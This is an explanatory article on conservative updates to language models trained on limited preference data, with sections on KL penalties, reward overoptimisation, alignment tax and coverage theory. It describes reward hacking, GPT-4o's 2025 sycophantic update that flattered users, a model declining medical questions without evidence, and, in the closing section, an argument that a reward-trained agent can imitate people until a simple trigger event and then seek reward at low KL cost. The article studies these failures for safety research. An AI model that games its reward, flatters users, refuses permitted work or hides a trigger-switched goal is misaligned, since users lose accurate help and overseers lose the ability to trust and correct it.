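# Conservative updates to language models from limited preference data

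## What is a conservative update, and what is it meant to prevent?

A conservative update changes a language model's behaviour only where there is good evidence of an improvement. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. It matters for language models because developers adjust them using people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and these judgements are scarce. Developers may have only a few tens of thousands of them to steer a model that can receive and produce almost any text. Training also changes how the model responds to prompts for which nobody has judged replies, and it sometimes spoils behaviour that worked before. A conservative update is meant to prevent these losses, which are called regressions.

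In an early case of regression, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, InstructGPT, got worse on public language benchmarks when it was trained on human feedback. The developers mixed ordinary pretraining text back into the training to recover the lost performance, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods.

### A model as a policy over whole responses

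A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the response so far. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. We can therefore treat the model as a rule that takes a prompt x and assigns each possible response y a probability, π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy. The model before the update is the reference policy, π_ref, which some papers call the baseline, the base policy or the safe policy.

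The number of possible responses is enormous even for short texts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue passages from books by 24 tokens and collected 5,000 human comparisons. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each passage has about 10^113 possible continuations. Nearly all of these are gibberish to which the model gives almost no probability, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the comparisons.

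Training still worked when the task was to make text cheerful or vividly descriptive. People preferred the cheerful text to the untuned model's 88% of the time, and the descriptive text 86% of the time. Training worked less well for summarising articles, where models trained on 60,000 comparisons learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. How much a model can learn from a given number of comparisons depends on how well what it learns generalises to texts people did not compare.

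### Where the judgements come from

Usually, a labeller reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, give an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer. Preference data consists of many such records. Each contains the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not the reason for the choice, which in this example could have been accuracy or the polite caveat.

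Some interfaces offer a scale of five or eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. A win is also only relative. Lambert points out that the labeller picks one response even if both are wrong.

Collecting preference data is slow and expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks, as a smaller one, and expects buyers to discard a good part of the early batches. The judgements are also noisy. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, and with the hired labellers 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% on summaries. Part of any budget therefore goes to averaging out disagreement, and only the rest to covering new cases.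 *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) names the limited pool of good preference data as a key bottleneck. Many teams now use judgements from other AI models instead, which cost far less, but the difficulty then becomes how closely those judgements match human ones.

### From judgements to a reward

To train on comparisons, developers need to turn them into a score. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

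P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between the rewards of two responses means that people are equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 means that they prefer the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change these figures, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

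Nobody can observe r directly, so developers estimate it with a reward model, usually a copy of the language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They train this copy to maximize the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the labellers' choices. The finished reward model is useful for training because it can score any response to any prompt. The problem is that developers cannot tell from a score alone whether the labellers compared hundreds of similar texts or none.

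### Reward minus distance

The usual next step is to change the policy so that it earns more reward, with a charge for moving away from the reference policy. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over the training prompts and over responses that the new policy writes. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) under the new policy, in units called nats. The penalty weight β sets the price of each nat. Ziegler and colleagues gave two main reasons for the charge: it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and it keeps the text coherent and on topic when labellers are judging only its style.

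This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course that goes with the book, suggests reading it as a "reward-tilted reference": take the old policy, multiply each response's probability by exp(r/β), and rescale.

Suppose the reference policy gives replies A and B with probability 50% each, and A's reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy makes A e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as B, so the probabilities become 88% and 12%. Raising A to 100% would add 0.12 to the expected reward but 0.18 to the penalty, so the optimum stays at 88%. A β of 5 would give A only 55%, while a β of 0.1 would give it more than 99.99%.

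Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), rearranges this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward gap between two responses to the same prompt is then β times the gap between their values of log(π/π_ref), because Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. Developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the preference data, aiming at the same optimum without training a separate reward model.

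The solution depends on the reward, the old probability and the penalty weight, but not on how much evidence supports the reward. A reward gap of 1 shifts the policy by the same amount whether it is based on a thousand comparisons or extrapolated from an unrelated topic.

### The definition

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) state the stricter idea most clearly, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. They were concerned with systems that run on many devices and are hard to patch, and with medical treatments whose results take years to appear. In both cases, a bad update could do harm for a long time before anyone corrected it. Their method improves on the old policy where it can guarantee an improvement and keeps the old policy where the uncertainty is too high. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, describe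 the same division as deferring to the old policy. A new action must have enough observations behind it and look at least as good as the old policy's average result. Where no action passes both tests, the method follows the old policy.

Carried over to language models, the definition needs a reference policy, a set of preference data, and a standard of proof, which consists of a tolerated loss ζ and a tolerated chance of failure δ. A new policy π is a conservative update of π_ref if it meets two conditions:

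- π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) for every prompt and response on which the data fall short of the standard;
- with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average quality of π's responses is no more than ζ below that of π_ref's.

Adding a third reply, C, shows how a conservative update differs from the penalised objective. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B 40% each and C 20%. Labellers have compared A with B many times but have never judged C. The reward model scores A one point above B, based on the comparisons, and C one point above A, by extrapolation. With β = 0.5, the reward-tilted policy gives C 76%. A conservative update may change how A and B split their combined 80%, but it leaves C at 20%.

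If C really is the best reply, the conservative update has missed it. This limitation is deliberate, since the definition compares the new model with the old model rather than with the best possible model. The old model therefore needs to be acceptable to begin with, because the update leaves unchanged any fault on which there are no data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a method that returns to the old policy when the data don't justify a change, explicitly assumes that the old policy's risk is already within the permitted level.

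The definition is also hard to apply. Laroche and colleagues worked mainly with small environments, where one can count how often each action occurred in each situation, and they set a minimum count. With open-ended text, two people rarely judge the same hundred-word reply to the same prompt, so nearly every count is zero or one. Practical methods have to replace the count, and they differ mostly in what they replace it with.

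### Other kinds of caution

Several common practices that sound like conservative updates limit only the size of each training step. A small learning rate does this, and so does clipping in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm of the early large systems. According to Liu and colleagues, PPO limits how far the probability of a response may move from its value under the previous version of the policy. But the previous version changes too, so if every round allowed a probability to rise by a fifth, fifty rounds would allow it to rise about 9,000-fold. Laroche and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that guarantee only the safety of a single step. In the long run, they argue, these methods arrive at the same policy as training without the safeguard, which is the policy that would be optimal if the estimates from the data were correct.

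Recent practice treats the two limits separately. According to Lambert, the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models of 2026, have no penalty for distance from a reference policy, but both still restrain drift between the model in training and the model that generated its samples. This is little evidence about training on limited human feedback, because such recipes rely largely on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and those are much harder to exploit than a reward model.

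Early stopping, which means ending training while the reward is still rising, limits the total change to the model, but it doesn't distinguish changes supported by evidence from those that aren't. It keeps any unsupported changes made before the stopping point and excludes well-supported improvements that needed more training.

People also call a model "conservative" when it often refuses requests. This everyday sense can conflict with the one used here. If the old model answered medical questions well and an update makes it decline them, with no judgements showing that people are better off, the update is not conservative, even though the new model behaves more cautiously.

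### Thin responses and thin prompts

Preference data can be insufficient in two ways. In the first, the prompts are familiar but the responses are new. Labellers may have compared thousands of answers to cooking questions, all short paragraphs from the old model. If training then pushes the model towards long answers full of tables, the reward model is scoring a style that no labeller has seen. This is the usual setting for overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Huang, Zhan and colleagues describe it as drift away from the preferred responses that the data cover. Theorists measure the shift with the coverage coefficient, which is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from the new policy π.

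In the second case, the prompts are new. Even if every comparison concerns cooking, an update can also change the model's answers about tax law, because the same network weights produce both. The new answers may be worse even if they are ordinary replies that the old model could easily have written, and nobody has compared any replies to such questions.

Researchers have tested reward models on the two shortages separately. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a reward model with an explicit score was trained on comparisons about mathematics. It picked the better response 98% of the time on similar material, 92% when the wording was new, and 56%, not far above guessing, when the subject was new. When the policy's own probabilities served as the score, as in DPO, accuracy was 97% on similar material and 52% in both other cases. *On the Limited Generalization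 Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also found the explicit kind more accurate when the responses were new. The two papers disagree about new prompts. The 2024 paper again found the explicit kind more accurate, while the 2025 paper found the DPO kind as accurate or more accurate across its tests as a whole. Good accuracy on one kind of new material does not guarantee good accuracy on the other.

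*Conformal Policy Control* addresses unfamiliar responses by capping the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) addresses changes on other prompts. It selects fine-tuning examples so that the model improves on a target task while its outputs on a separate reference set of prompts stay the same. The standard KL penalty averages over the training prompts only, so if those are all about cooking, a change in the model's answers about tax law does not increase the penalty.

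## What goes wrong when a model is trained on thin feedback?

Researchers have measured the damage from both shortages, unfamiliar responses and unfamiliar prompts.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive because it requires judgements at many points in training, and the differences between neighbouring points are so small that each point needs many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT and treated its score as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the winner. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of the labels and optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies. Because gold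 scores cost almost nothing, they could track true and apparent quality together.

They improved the policies with PPO, which changes the model's weights, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged but in effect gives a new policy, whose KL divergence from the old one is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

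In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy scores 0, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement wears away. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. Since KL is d squared, a policy with four times the KL of the best one has lost everything it gained. For reinforcement learning, the multiple is e², or about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is looser, and they note that it probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

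Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the policy could move further from its starting point before quality fell. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the safe distance depends mainly on the reward model.

For the curve to turn down, the proxy's errors must be systematic, because random error alone is not enough to make true quality fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Only half of any apparent gain is then real, but the true reward still rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for instance, the proxy may score longer answers higher even at lengths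 where the extra text no longer helps.

The experiment involved no human judgements, but an earlier one with human data had a similar result. Lambert reports that Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further increases in the policy's score on that reward model no longer came with increases on the other.

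### How much the number of comparisons matters

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. To check whether the small datasets had meant too little training, they went over the same comparisons four times instead of once. This did not change the gold score, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Larger reward models needed just as many comparisons to do much better than chance, but other results inside OpenAI contradicted this finding, so the threshold may not be general. Gao and colleagues also found no clean formula linking a and b to the amount of data.

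Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with current open models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on new prompts. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the square root of log M specifically.

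A simple model explains why growth should be slow. Treat the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and picking it costs roughly log n nats. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data carry no information about the rest. Once the policy is choosing among more candidates than the comparisons can rank, further selection is guesswork. The possible gain is therefore at most

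σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Setting p to 1 for simplicity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 37%. Ten times as much data justifies moving about 2.3 nats further.

Real reward models do better than this in one respect, because they generalise from judged responses to similar ones, whereas the model treats every response as independent. In the experiment, Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest a thousand. The results therefore can't separate the value of more prompts from the value of more comparisons. The peaks are also a best case, because finding them required the gold scores, and a developer with only the proxy doesn't know where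 to stop. They also used no human labels, and they reweighted or selected samples from an existing model instead of training a policy.

*Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (2025) measures how the amount of feedback affects trained policies, though its models generate the movements of several agents at once, not text. With one ranking for every two training examples, the policy moved away from the reference policy and got worse. With more rankings, the policy performed better at the same KL divergence, although increasing the divergence further eventually reduced performance again.

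### Losses on prompts nobody judged

When this kind of training makes a model worse at other tasks, developers call the loss an "alignment tax". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues measured it in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by comparing their models with the original GPT-3. The new models did worse at answering questions about a passage (the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks), picking the most likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and translating French into English.

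The feedback included few examples of these tasks. Only 2.6% of the prompts in the reward model's dataset asked questions to be answered from a supplied text, and more than 96% of the training data was in English. Mixing in pretraining text reduced all the declines and raised the HellaSwag score above its original level, but scores on the other three tasks stayed below GPT-3's. Raising the penalty for distance from the starting model to 100 times its usual weight greatly lowered the reward and still did not fully restore the reading scores. The new models had also been fine-tuned on written demonstrations before the preference stage, so comparisons with the original GPT-3 don't show how much of the damage came from preference training.

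Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, isolate the preference stage better. They applied DPO to two open chat models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using public datasets of about 43,000 human comparisons each, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They then tested the models on general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, coding and mathematics. For each dataset, they also trained on a random 5% of the comparisons, just over 2,000. The table gives the changes in percentage points. Preference accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability.

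| Model and feedback | Average ability lost, all data | Average ability lost, 5% of data | Preference accuracy gained, all data | Preference accuracy gained, 5% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 | 2.09 | 3.76 | 3.16 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 | 1.08 | 8.67 | 7.00 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 | 1.13 | 3.33 | 1.92 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 | 0.70 | 8.06 | 3.46 |

In every row, training on more feedback of the same kind reduced performance more on tasks the feedback didn't cover. Llama gained especially little from the extra data relative to the harm, since a twentieth of the data produced more than four-fifths of the gain and well under half of the decline. The cause may be longer training rather than the extra comparisons themselves. Both runs went through their data three times, so the full run took about twenty times as many steps.

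Which comparisons are used in training matters, as well as how many. Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs by how strongly the old model already favoured one response over the other, with extra weight where it favoured the response that people chose, and trained a separate policy on each fifth. Although each fifth had the same number of pairs, training on the one with the weakest prior preferences lowered general ability by 0.08 points, while training on the one with the strongest lowered it by 3.48.

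An average over benchmarks can hide very uneven damage. In a preregistered study of a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained on 549 preference pairs about company filings. Most of the pairs rewarded a long analytical answer over a shortened one with the figures and dates removed. The rest rewarded calling the right software tool over the wrong one. Yuan then tested three tasks, repeating the training with eight random seeds:

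- Writing tool calls, which the pairs covered, lost 3.5 points.
- Pulling a company, section and date out of a passage, which no pair covered, lost 0.55 points, within the margin that Yuan had set in advance for "no real change".
- Sorting requests under one of five labels, which no pair covered either, lost 30 points.

So a lack of coverage did not by itself predict a loss. Yuan tentatively attributes the difference to the form of the answer, since a bare label is very unlike the long prose preferred in most of the training pairs. Familiar content may also have helped, because at least half of the passages concerned the same companies and sections as the training pairs, while the sorting task had no such overlap. Three tasks are too few to decide between these explanations. The sorting task got worse even though the training adjusted only 0.034% of the model's parameters and included a term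 to keep the preferred responses likely.

Yuan also nearly reported a loss of ability that had not happened. Partway through training, accuracy on the passage task appeared to drop to 62%. In most of the "errors", the model wrote "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the reverse. Counting those answers as correct raised accuracy to 99%. A change of format can matter to software that reads the output, but it doesn't mean the model can no longer find the answer.

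### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known regression in a deployed model came from a much larger supply of feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In one exchange that Lambert cites, a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

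OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) contains the company's fullest explanation of the update. It combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

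Before release, the new model did well on the standard test sets, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the user trial results. Afterwards it added tests for sycophancy and committed to letting problems of behaviour or personality block a launch even when test results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to try some models with volunteers before launch. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter notice from earlier that week, had attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and said OpenAI would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

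The cause is only partly known. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Neither account gives the number of ratings, the weight of each signal, or the result of training the same model without the ratings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes.

Even so, a misleading signal explains the episode better than thin data does. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so ratings were probably not scarce. The user trial is stronger evidence, because it in effect collected fresh feedback on the new model's own responses, and that feedback was also favourable. Such feedback is what one would use to correct a reward model that was scoring responses unlike those in its training data. OpenAI lacked information about how people fare after weeks of being agreed with. A conservative update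 that measured quality by user ratings could have let the same change through, because the ratings supported it.

### Which errors more data would cure

Labellers disagree, so a small sample of comparisons can favour the worse response by chance. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. More comparisons of the same kind reliably reduce this random error. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of their labels, the peak gold score still rose with the number of comparisons, much as it did without the added noise.

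Collecting more comparisons of the old model's responses improves feedback on unfamiliar responses only slowly. The extra comparisons will include a few more of the unusual responses that the new policy comes to favour, but these will still be rare in any sample of reasonable size. Collecting judgements of the new policy's own responses would provide the missing feedback faster.

Adding comparisons on prompts that already have feedback doesn't reduce losses on prompts that have none, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments those losses grew. Text from outside the feedback did help InstructGPT.

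More data can do harm when the judgements reward the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. They acknowledge that their own experiment leaves out such errors, since the gold model's labels are correct by definition. The split-data test also misses any bias the labellers share, because both reward models learn it.

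Suppose people prefer a flattering reply to an honest one 60% of the time, although the honest one serves them better. If flattery wins 24 of 40 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 75%. That includes an even split, so a cautious method would keep the old behaviour. With 10,000 comparisons at the same rate, the interval is 59% to 61%, and the same method would switch to flattery.

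## Does a KL penalty keep a model within what its data cover?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, but it doesn't reliably keep the policy within the range of responses that labellers have judged. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the change in a response's probability, while coverage worsens in proportion to the change. A policy can therefore make a very rare response common with only a small penalty.

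### How far a reward model's accuracy carries over

Suppose the judged responses came from π_ref. A reward model fitted to those judgements should be fairly accurate, on average, for the kinds of responses that π_ref writes. The developer needs to know how accurate it will be for the responses that a new policy π writes. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, relate the two using the coverage coefficient,

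C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where the average runs over prompts and over responses from π. If the policy hasn't changed, every ratio is 1 and so is C. If π always gives a response that π_ref gave 1% of the time, C is 100.

Let e be the reward model's error on a response, measured relative to other responses to the same prompt, and let ε be the root-mean-square size of that error under π_ref. Averaging over responses from π is the same as averaging over responses from π_ref and weighting each by π/π_ref. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

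E_π|e| = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |e|] ≤ √E_ref[(π/π_ref)²] · ε = √C(π) · ε.

The last step holds because the average squared ratio under π_ref equals the average ratio under π. With C = 100, the average error on the new policy's responses can be ten times the typical error on the old policy's. Since ε² is roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, making up for the shift would take about a hundred times as many comparisons.

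This is a worst case, in which the reward model's errors lie exactly where the new policy has moved. Training makes it more likely, because the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. But the coefficient does not account for generalisation, where data on some responses help predict others. Jiang and Xie (2025) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that if the quantity to be learned is a weighted sum of known features, the data only need to vary along the features that the new policy's behaviour involves. Coverage in that sense can be good even if some of the probability ratios are infinite.

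### A small KL divergence can hide a large shift

Suppose π_ref gives a certain response a probability of 0.000001. The new policy gives it 0.1 and scales down all the other responses in proportion. Then

KL = 0.1 · log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.151 − 0.095 ≈ 1.06 nats,

C = 0.1 · 100,000 + 0.9 · 0.9 ≈ 10,000.

A KL divergence of about 1 nat is usually a modest change. Picking the best of n = 7 samples gives a KL divergence of 1.09 nats and a coverage coefficient of n²/(2n − 1), or only about 3.8. Another policy with nearly the same KL divergence can have a coverage coefficient more than 2,000 times as large.

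The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities, each time raising the response's probability to 0.1. The last column shows how many times the response would be expected to appear among 100,000 judged responses from the old model.

| Old probability | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Expected appearances in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 11 | 100 |
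| 1 in 1 million | 1.06 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.75 | 10 million | 0.0001 |

Making the response a thousand times rarer to begin with adds 0.69 nats to the KL divergence but multiplies the coverage coefficient, C, by about a thousand. The KL divergence sets a lower bound on C but no upper bound. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so C is at least e^KL. A policy at 10 nats therefore has a coefficient of at least 22,026, but a policy at 1 nat can have any coefficient from about 2.7 upwards.

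The usual checks would miss an error on such a response. If the reward model overrates the one-in-a-million response by 10 points and scores every other response correctly, its root-mean-square error on the old model's responses is only 0.01, but the new policy's average score is 1 point too high.

Training with a KL penalty can easily produce a shift like this. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the response's probability from one in a million to 10% if the reward model scores it 1.16 points above the rest, and to 77% if the gap is 1.5 points. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1.5 points means that people would prefer the response 82% of the time, so an error of this size would not be extreme for a reward model. If rewards span a range of R, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by almost exp(R/β). *GARDO*, a 2025 paper on image generators, shows that the penalty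 also does not help choose between two outputs that were equally likely under the reference policy, because the ratio of their new probabilities depends only on their scores, right or wrong.

### What a guarantee requires of the data

Some methods have a theoretical guarantee of finding a good policy only if the data cover every policy they might produce, while others need the data to cover just one good policy.

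Jiang and Xie explain the difference with a simple choice among options whose average rewards must be estimated. For example, suppose labellers have judged one candidate reply 1,000 times and approved it 900 times. They have judged each of 1,000 other replies only three times, and each of those is acceptable half the time. By chance, about 125 of these others will have been approved all three times. A method that picks the highest average will choose one of them, although the well-tested reply is much better. The method would be safe only if labellers had judged all 1,001 replies often enough.

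A method that ranks replies by the low end of a 95% confidence interval avoids the mistake. The low end is about 88% for the well-tested reply and 29% for a reply with three approvals out of three. Theorists call this approach pessimism. If the intervals hold, the chosen reply is at least as good as its own low estimate, which is at least as high as the best reply's low estimate. The loss is therefore no more than the gap between the best reply's true quality and its low estimate. This limit doesn't depend on how much is known about the other replies.

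For policies, with n comparisons and leaving out constants and logarithms, the two guarantees are

- all-policy: loss ≲ √(max C(π)/n), where the maximum runs over every policy the method could choose;
- single-policy: loss ≲ √(C(π*)/n), where π* is the policy one hopes to match.

The single-policy guarantee holds for any choice of π*. If π* is the reference policy, C is 1, and the guarantee means that the new policy will not be much worse than the old one, which is the second condition in the definition of a conservative update. However, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if the best policy's coefficient is infinite, no method can guarantee to do better than the policy that produced the data.

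Methods that rely on a KL penalty alone generally lack the single-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that PPO and DPO need all-policy coverage in a simplified setting, and they illustrate the problem with an example that has four possible replies. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons. The old policy gives a decent reply 50% of the time, a bad one 49.9% of the time, and each of two rare replies 0.05% of the time. The developer knows that one of the rare replies is excellent and the other is as bad as the common bad one, but not which is which.

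About one dataset in seven will contain neither of the rare replies, and the reward model may then give the wrong one a high reward. In that case, a β of 0.05 gives the wrong rare reply a probability of 96%. A β of 0.5 avoids this but leaves the common bad reply with a probability of 27%, even though the data clearly show that it is bad. An intermediate β of 0.15 does fairly well here, giving the decent reply a probability of 94%. But Huang and colleagues also build a more elaborate example in which every β is either too small or too large. To fix this, they add a χ² term that penalizes the coverage coefficient directly.

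*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that single-policy coverage is enough when a KL penalty is combined with pessimism, and that no method can avoid depending on that coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes that earlier analyses typically needed all-policy coverage, and relaxes this requirement for a penalty that measures KL in the opposite direction. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), which studies tasks with several steps, still assumes that the data cover the target policy.

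These results measure success by the penalised objective, so the policy to match is the one that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. If the data came from the reference policy, that policy's coefficient is always finite, because no ratio exceeds exp(R/β), but it can still be too large to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on each ratio is about 22,026.

### When the reference policy is itself an imitation

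A KL penalty uses the reference policy as the standard of acceptable behaviour. But a language model is trained to predict text that people wrote, so it only approximates the behaviour of the people a developer might trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a policy close to this approximation doesn't also keep it close to how those people behave.

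One reason a KL penalty can keep a new policy close to an imitation of trusted people, but not to the people themselves, is that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Distance does, so two towns that are each within a kilometre of a third are within two kilometres of each other. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, the imitation takes it 1% of the time, and the new policy copies the imitation exactly. The KL divergence of the new policy from the imitation is 0, and that of the people from the imitation is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. But the divergence of the new policy from the people is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what they never do. If the new policy took the action half the time, its divergence from the imitation would still be only about 1.6 nats.

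Training a model to imitate people reduces the KL divergence of people's behavior from the model's. This penalizes the model heavily for giving too little probability to things people do, but only lightly for giving a little probability to things they don't do.

Cohen and colleagues build the rest of their argument on four premises:

1. In a situation unlike its training data, a careful predictor can't rule out much. It has to leave some probability on actions that the people would never take.
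2. An agent trained to earn reward can find those actions and make them common. If the imitation gives a kind of behaviour probability p, switching to it completely costs only log(1/p) nats.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
4. A predictor that favours simple explanations will be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour in new situations.

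An agent can therefore earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitative policy. This is dangerous if the reward is flawed, because the highest-scoring policies then often exploit the flaws.

They prove this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that uses every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of its data and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^(−L). Any program that predicts the people's behaviour can be changed to behave the same way until some event E happens, and from then on to take the actions that earn the most reward. The change adds Δ bits to describe the event, the reward and a target level of reward, plus a small fixed amount of code.

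If E has never happened, the original and modified programs have made identical predictions, so the data leave their relative weights unchanged. The modified programs together keep at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the weight. Switching to reward-seeking after E therefore adds at most Δ · log 2 nats to the KL divergence, or about 0.69 nats per bit. For a 30-bit instruction, that is at most 21 nats in total, however long the agent acts afterwards.

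More training data hardly helps. An event that has already happened can no longer serve as the trigger, but new simple events keep arriving. Even reaching a step whose number is easy to describe, such as step 10^100, counts as a simple event. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent also incurs no KL penalty while it waits, since imitating the reference policy has a KL divergence of zero.

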